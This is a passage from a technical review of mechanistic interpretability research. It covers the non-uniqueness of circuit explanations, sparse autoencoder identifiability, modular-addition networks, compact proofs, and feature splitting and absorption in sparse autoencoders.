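Part of this variety is only a matter of naming. In a circuit from another XOR network, one neuron means "the inputs are not both on" and another means "neither input is on". A third neuron fits two gates equally well, "either of these is true" and "the first of these is true". If neither input is on, then the inputs are not both on, so the two gates give the same answer on every input. A researcher could tell them apart only by forcing the neurons into a combination that no input produces. But Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations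 as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and that is a real disagreement about which neurons carry out the computation.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but did not reduce it to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

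None of these networks resembles a large language model, whose circuits no one can enumerate. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they put the burden of proof on those who think it does.

### How a flexible mapping can fit any algorithm

So far each variable has corresponded to whole neurons. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines distributed interchange interventions. In these, the researcher applies a reversible function to the activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers and then reverses the function. Most researchers use only linear functions, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the function to be linear.

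Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task counts as an explanation of any network that performs it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
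- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions make the proof possible. Since every input has its own activation, a mapping can work like a lookup table that matches each activation to the values the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, the mapping has to return an activation to the network, and it can return one that produces the output the algorithm requires. The mapping is in effect running the algorithm itself, using the network's activations only to identify the inputs.

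Sutter and colleagues then showed that they could train such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language networks, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the network must predict the recipient's name. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Using a neural network as the mapping, they reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia networks with random weights. These untrained networks could not do the task, so they do not meet the theorem's last assumption, and the match cannot show that the networks used the algorithm.

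The largest network tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly from the start of training. A linear mapping came close to a perfect score only once training had finished.

As a remedy, Sutter and colleagues recommend allowing only linear mappings when a researcher has reason to think the relevant features are linear. That assumption could mislead in cases like the circular arrangement of weekdays described earlier. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the answer.

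Testing mappings on data they were not trained on is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A lookup table would fail in this way, but a mapping that had found a general variable for word order should still work. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best grounds for settling these questions. They trace the problem to an older debate about the brain. An early proposal held that a physical system performs a computation whenever some mapping links the system's states to those of the computation, but a series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet.

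### When dictionary learning has a unique answer

Training an SAE poses a related problem, because it has to determine both a list of feature directions and a set of strengths for each activation. Mathematicians call this task dictionary learning and have studied when it has a unique solution. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from their order and sign. This is a weaker requirement than finding the network's true features, but a method that gives different features on each run cannot be finding the true ones every time.

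Two decompositions can use the same set of directions but assign them different strengths. In the earlier SAE example, the activation (2, 0.3) equals 2.225 of the Arabic direction (1, 0) plus 0.375 of the DNA direction (−0.6, 0.8). If strengths may be negative, it also equals 1.775 of the Arabic direction minus 0.375 of the Hebrew direction (−0.6, −0.8). Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so neither reconstruction error nor the number of active features distinguishes them.

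A condition called restricted isometry rules out such cases. If $D$ is the grid of feature directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every $z$ with few enough active features. A change in the strengths must then produce a change of similar size in the activation. The three directions above fail this condition for any $\delta$ below 1, since strengths of 1.2, 1 and 1 add up to no activation at all.

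The condition also limits how much the strengths can vary for a given reconstruction error. Suppose two sets of strengths, using the same directions, each rebuild the same activation to within a distance $e$. The two rebuilt activations are at most $2e$ apart, so the strengths differ by at most $2e/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. With $e = 0.3$, this limit is 0.67 when $\delta = 0.19$ and 6 when $\delta = 0.99$. Reducing the error therefore narrows the range of possible answers only if the directions of features that occur together are distinct enough.

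Checking every combination of thousands of features is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. They proved that both the directions and the strengths are then nearly unique if the error is low, no two features always occur together, and the strengths vary enough.

They identify three reasons why standard SAEs may fall short:

- Standard SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they often learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions.
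- Nothing in the usual training objective keeps the directions distinct.
- The encoder is a single multiplication followed by a cut-off, which is often too simple to find the best strengths even when the directions are known.

Nelson and colleagues changed all three. On artificial data built from 4,096 known directions, the overlap between the features active in two runs rose from 11 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. On activations from a Pythia network with 160 million parameters, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four they compared but also the lowest overlap, at 38 per cent. They attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of training this design.

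Even a unique decomposition could reflect the SAE's objective more than the network. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out which sets of features can minimise that objective. One result is that no optimal set contains a feature that is active only when a particular other feature is active.

Suppose a network represents dogs with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the dog is a Labrador, so a Labrador is (1, 1). An SAE with a "dog" feature and a "Labrador" feature needs a total strength of 2 to represent a Labrador. A single feature pointing at (1, 1) needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, with no more error. The objective therefore favours one feature for Labradors and another for the remaining dogs, even though the network has a general dog direction. A researcher who saw only the SAE might wrongly conclude that the network has no general concept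 of a dog.

The same saving is available whenever an activation uses two features. Dorrell shows that with an unlimited number of features, one optimal solution is the lookup table mentioned earlier, which gives every data point its own feature. Adding features moves the SAE toward it. These results describe an idealised objective, and particular SAE designs may behave differently. However, Dorrell found no violations of the rule among 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language network, when the text resembled the SAE's training data. Violations appeared on French and German text and on computer code.

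### Simplicity as an extra condition

When many explanations pass a test, choosing the simplest may still leave more than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is on. A circuit with A alone reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with B alone or with both. The two single-neuron circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between them.

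Interventions on single neurons do show which circuit is correct. If a researcher holds A at 0, the network still copies its input through B, but the circuit with A alone then always outputs 0. Holding B at 0 rules out the circuit with B alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every test, and the preference for small circuits would have excluded it.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use simplicity more carefully, separating what a network does from the diagram of parts a researcher uses to describe it. They propose compressive refinement, which replaces the diagram with one that takes fewer bits to describe while keeping the behaviour the same or within a chosen tolerance. In one of their examples, a network classifies animals and their colours. With ten of each, a table of every combination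 has 100 entries, while separate tables for animal and colour have 20 in total.

The total description length of an explanation has two parts. Representation complexity, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the cost of describing the parts and their connections. Interpretation complexity, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the cost of explaining those parts in terms a person understands. A refinement shortens the total only if it saves at least as much on the first as it adds to the second:

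$$L^{\text{rep}}_{\text{old}} - L^{\text{rep}}_{\text{new}} \ge L^{\text{int}}_{\text{new}} - L^{\text{int}}_{\text{old}}.$$

If a new diagram saves 1,000 bits but its parts take 1,200 more bits to explain, it is a worse explanation. This rule gives researchers a reason to reject the elaborate mappings in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, which take many bits to explain.

Interpretation complexity depends on the reader, and no one can measure it directly. Gauderis and colleagues avoid measuring it by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts they expect people to find easier, such as sparse ones. Their guarantee that compression improves explanations holds only if people do find those parts easier. The framework also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since two diagrams can have the same length, and a different code can change which of two diagrams is shorter.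 It is still a theory that has yet to be turned into practical tools.

### From a good fit to a mechanism

Like Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, the mathematical results show that a better fit does not by itself identify the mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles for identifying mechanisms, drawn partly from the history of neuroscience. They argue that researchers should treat their choice of parts as a hypothesis and check how far each finding depends on the way they measured it. Researchers should then show that the network uses the information they found, and determine what operation each part performs and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions, such as different training runs.

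The step from causal relevance to causal role is the easiest to miss. When neuroscientists temporarily silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once. Permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit, so the immediate effect had come from disturbing other circuits. Networks can also compensate when a researcher ablates an attention head. An ablation may therefore show that a part matters without showing what it does. To identify a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend interventions for which rival accounts predict different results, such as the swap from (0, 1) to (0, 0) that separated the two XOR algorithms.

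Another response is to accept that several explanations can be valid. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also drops the requirement of uniqueness, since more than one mapping can link the same pair of models, and develops ways to compare circuits through simplified representations of them.

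Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence for this view in real language networks. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia networks with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for the same task, continuing a repeated sequence of tokens, and only the frequency of the tokens varied. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every network above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

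*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find several circuits therefore need to test each one on the inputs that produced the others. In these tests, they also need to keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every connection leaving a selected part can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

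## Tests on small networks whose workings are known

The correct explanation of a large language network is unknown, so researchers judge an interpretability model of one indirectly, by its error or its effect on predictions. They can check an explanation directly when people designed the machine, or when the network is small enough to run on every possible input. They can then see whether a refinement that improves these indirect measures also makes the explanation more accurate.

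### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings are known, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip was used in the Apple I computer and has 3,510 transistors (electrical switches). Another team had photographed it and built an exact simulation, so Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and wire while the processor started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

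Engineers know how this processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The unit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least part of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, as a researcher might ablate parts of a network. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because those transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that only that game happened to need. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude from such a result that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

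Other methods gave similarly mixed results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the five examples shown directly helped set it. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised all the transistors' activity with six components and compared these with 25 known signals. Some components matched the clock pulse that keeps the processor in time, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

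Those signals are real, but none of the methods revealed how the processor carries out an instruction. A lack of data can't be the reason, since the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of complete recordings per second. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the removals if the processor had been repeating a single operation, and that the statistical methods should look for a hierarchy. The same risks apply to neural networks. A feature whose ablation ruins a network's performance on French may do a general job that French requires, and a feature may match a real signal without revealing much about how the network uses that signal.

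### Addition on a clock face

Nobody designs the internal workings of a trained network, so researchers have no design to check an explanation against. They can instead train a small network on a task with a simple mathematical structure and test their claims on every input. The most common task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with 12 hours, 10 + 3 = 1.

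In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it answered nearly all the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

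Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
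$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The first gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The correct answer scores 1, its neighbours (12 and 2) each score 0.87, and the opposite answer, 7, scores −1.

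With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right one. The network therefore uses several circles at once and adds up the scores. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score for answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each $\alpha_k$ is a weight. If all the weights were 1, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score −1.97.

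This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent. When they removed everything from the output except the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the simplified version did the task better than the full network. This is strong evidence that these frequencies produce the network's correct answers, but explaining its remaining errors would require the parts that the simplified version leaves out.

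### A second algorithm, and doubts about the first

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59, some with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The networks with fixed attention also placed numbers on circles but used a different method to add them, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza algorithm.

A pizza network averages the two points. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock again. The method is weakest when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza formula therefore multiplies each wave by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3.

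To compare the formulas, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time and removed the rest. The pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the output, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. It also had three weaker circles, on which numbers opposite each other on a main circle were close together. With all six circles, it answered every pair correctly.

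Both kinds of network contain circles, so the circles alone don't show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza method. The formula that best fits a network's complete output can also describe the wrong mechanism. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in a pizza network's full output, while the pizza formula explained only 86 per cent. They traced this to weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which help most where the pizza method is weakest. When they isolated the part of the calculation that carries out the pizza method, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula 85 per cent.

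Yip and colleagues also explained a step that both earlier papers had treated as a black box, which is how the MLP doubles the angle. Write $s$ for the angle of the sum $a+b$ and $t$ for the angle of a candidate answer. The MLP approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{s}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(t+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(s-t),$$

which is largest when the candidate is correct. Each neuron has its own value of $\phi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Adding up the neurons' contributions gives the integral, in the same way that a student estimates an area with a bar chart.

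Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then questioned the clock account itself in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied 703 networks of four designs, as well as a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza account predicts, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that a network could in theory add the angles before the MLP, as in the clock account, but that this does not happen in practice.

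The two networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues had found that the distance between the two inputs strongly affected the correct answer's score in the pizza network but affected it much less in the clock network. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much of this difference a description of the algorithm is meant to cover.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer a more general description based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Networks use a looser version of this method. The neurons of each frequency give high scores to a set of candidate answers that are close together on that frequency's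 circle, and only the correct answer scores high in all the sets. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and confirmed this for clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs.

This account and the disc result come from largely the same team, so independent tests would be valuable. Every revision has kept the original explanation's circles at the input, waves at the output and small number of frequencies. The revisions mostly concern the middle step, where the original evidence was weakest.

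### From addition to other operations

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but their solutions looked much messier because every frequency was present when researchers broke the activations down into the same waves as before. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: the first six powers are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 6 by 4, a network can add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. Exponents repeat every six steps, so 7 is equivalent to 1 and the answer is 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. When researchers use waves that suit these exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and they can see that the network is adding exponents.

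Ordering the numbers differently simplified the explanation, whereas adding more detail to the old description would only have lengthened the list of frequencies.

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a few cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the clock account to other groups. They proposed that a network represents each action as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and combines two actions by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case.

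Dashiell Stander and colleagues then trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions and reached a different explanation. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found circuits based on cosets, which are equal parts into which a group can be divided. With three cards, for example, two of the six possible shuffles move the first card to third place, and these form a coset. A network can identify a shuffle by finding several cosets that have only that shuffle in common. McCracken and colleagues regard this as the same strategy they found in modular addition, where the sets of candidates are only approximately cosets. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) also worked toward a unified account of group networks and used compact proofs to verify it.

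Most of these steps changed the underlying idea instead of adding detail to it. The pizza algorithm, the cosets and the exponents each replaced an account or a way of measuring that researchers had already applied in detail. Yip and colleagues did fill in a missing detail, but they needed the idea of an integral to do it, and McCracken and colleagues reached the most general account by leaving detail out. This short history covers tasks with unusually tidy mathematics, so it can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. It does show that an explanation can fit closely and be supported by ablations, yet later need replacing.

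### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablation tests an explanation on the changes a researcher thinks to make. The compact proofs described earlier are a stricter test because they must hold for every input. The researcher writes a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights, then proves that the bound is valid. The number of arithmetic operations in the program measures the proof's length.

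In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that each pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. Given 20, 22, 23 and 25, for example, it puts about 90 per cent of its attention on 25.

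Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that make different use of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | How it works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Splits the network into separate paths and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
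| Sub-cubic | Also groups together all numbers well below the largest | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The first simplification makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same kind and length across networks. The guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number, as expected if the explanation is correct.

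The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. A better way of bounding the sum of two terms raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 35 to 70 per cent with almost no change in the proof's length. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that no one has yet found a good way to use it in a proof.

Small errors cause a more serious problem, because a proof has to allow for the worst case of everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small effects, each changing a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the effects are independent, they will mostly cancel, usually leaving a total of about 0.1, but the proof must allow for all 100 pointing the same way, for a total of 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the proof fails even though the network still gives the correct answer in practice.

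Gross and colleagues encountered this problem when they simplified three of the matrices that determine attention. The combined error was small, but the largest error they could not rule out was orders of magnitude bigger, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. They suggest proving what happens in typical cases rather than the worst case, but this would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

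Yip and colleagues extended compact proofs to an MLP, which they explained as approximating an integral with rectangles. The real error of the approximation was between 3 and 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. Without running every input, they could only prove upper bounds on the error of between 48 and 70 per cent. This is better than no guarantee, but more than ten times the real error, because they had no quick way to calculate how far the rectangles' errors cancel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues among the later uses of compact proofs.

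Under this test, a refinement counts as progress only if it strengthens the guarantee or shortens the proof. Extra features that reduce the average error but have no known structure would do neither, since each one adds something to check in the proof. The standard may be too strict for large networks. Gross and colleagues could confirm their guarantees by brute force only because their sequences had at most four numbers, the longest length for which this was feasible.

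### How many features there are to find

Researchers can also use small networks to test whether the number of features an SAE finds levels off as the SAE gets larger. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compare the worry that the number will keep growing to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. They trained networks with 64 neurons on three parity tasks, in which the network must determine whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. Tasks this simple limit how many meaningful features the network can have.

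They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 features and sparsity penalties $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. Instead of counting every feature that was ever active, they calculated an effective number,

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity. Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature has 70 per cent of the activity and the others have 10 per cent each, $F$ is about 2.6.

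With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective number of features levelled off as the SAE grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every size tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the SAE splitting real features into spurious smaller ones. A researcher who used the weaker penalty would have kept finding apparent new features after all the real ones had been found.

However, a count that levels off can still be wrong. At a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed features altogether. The effective number also gives little weight to rare features, so an SAE could keep adding them with almost no effect on $F$. Bereska and colleagues accept that the absolute count depends on the SAE's design and recommend using it only to compare networks under identical settings. They also tested their measure of superposition on toy networks that represent 20 known features with 5 neurons. The measure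 closely followed the value calculated from the weights (a correlation of 0.94), but less closely when the SAE was very large.

### What small networks leave out

The cleanest explanations don't apply to all small networks. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Training conditions also matter, because Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without a penalty on large weights or some other restraint. That penalty helps to remove memorised answers that would complicate an explanation.

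Large networks are also harder to analyse. Nanda and colleagues point out that their network solved one task with one circuit, and that even this took a great deal of manual analysis. A language network has many circuits, and nobody can list all its possible inputs. There is also no formula for the correct output, so researchers have no known mathematical identity to look for in its activations.

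Success on a small network is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. Failure is more informative, and Jonas and Kording ask why anyone should trust a method on the brain if it can't cope with a simple processor. But even failure may reflect something peculiar to small systems. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this for the sake of simplicity. Researchers also first tested weight decomposition, a method for splitting up a network's weights, on toy networks, so the same caution applies to it.

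For SAEs, the most important difference may be that small networks often lack superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Bereska and colleagues studied transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, including some whose weights came directly from a human-written program. When forced to use fewer and fewer dimensions, these networks eventually stopped working without developing superposition. Bereska and colleagues think this is because overlapping features are useful only when few are active at once, and these tasks need most of their features for every input. The networks have the known mechanisms that a test needs, but they can't show whether an SAE would separate overlapping features in a language network.

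## What happens when sparse autoencoders are given more features

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with unlimited features would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller SAEs give a coarser summary of the same set. Later experiments confirmed that larger SAEs find features that smaller ones miss, but gave evidence against the rest of the conjecture.

### What larger SAEs gained

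Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations in their one-layer network with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the MLP's contribution to prediction remained. An SAE with 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of it, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. The larger SAE may also have had a weaker sparsity penalty, so the extra features may not account for the whole gain.

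In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through a commercial network, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The training loss fell steadily as they used more computing power, and all three SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations with fewer than 300 features active per token. However, many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2 per cent in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest therefore had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

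The larger SAEs covered more concepts. For example, the two larger ones had a group of features for earthquakes, and the smallest had no such group. To test coverage, the team gave Claude a phrase that named a concept and asked it to describe the five most active features. A person then judged whether any description identified that concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

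Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. An SAE had an even chance of having a feature for a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with roughly a billion live features. Other features can together carry information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but a researcher looking for a New York City feature would not find one.

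Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data and the same sparsity penalty. Five of them show the trend:

| Features | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
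| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column compares the network's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction with its loss when the activations are set to zero. The first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 features, reduced the squared error by 0.50. The last doubling added 64 times as many features as the first but reduced the error by only 0.07. All eight SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, so the largest may have needed more training.

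Leask and colleagues tested what the extra features contribute by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding a feature without a close match usually reduced the smaller SAE's error. One such feature activates on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive for the smallest SAE, and 0.29 higher for the SAE that had the feature.

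The other features mostly repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, so adding them tended to increase its error by counting the same information twice. The boundary between new and repeated features is partly arbitrary. After exploring the data, Leask and colleagues set it at a similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2, a family of open language networks from Google.

### Splitting a feature into narrower ones

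Bricken and colleagues found that a feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. They called this feature splitting. Their main example is base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, and the SAE with 4,096 had three. Of these three, one responded to letters in base64, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

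The network's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so one token made of digits never directly follows another. The digits feature accordingly raised the probability of other base64 characters much more than that of digits. By Bradley's standard, the split improves the explanation because the narrower features have different effects.

Splitting is less helpful when it hides what the narrower features have in common. One San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. One of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops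 and question marks. If the network's later layers respond to punctuation in general, the larger SAE has no feature for that category.

When a larger SAE splits a broad feature into narrower ones, the narrower labels are still true, and together they cover the same text as the broad label did. Researchers can often recover the broad feature by grouping features with similar directions or going back to a smaller SAE.

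### General features with gaps

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is always known. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on Gemma 2, one feature appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

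The "short" feature had partly replaced the general feature. Its direction contained about one fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's did, but it activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the network became much worse at naming the first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

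The sparsity penalty rewards this for the same reason as in Dorrell's example of dogs and Labradors. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so one active feature can represent both facts. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

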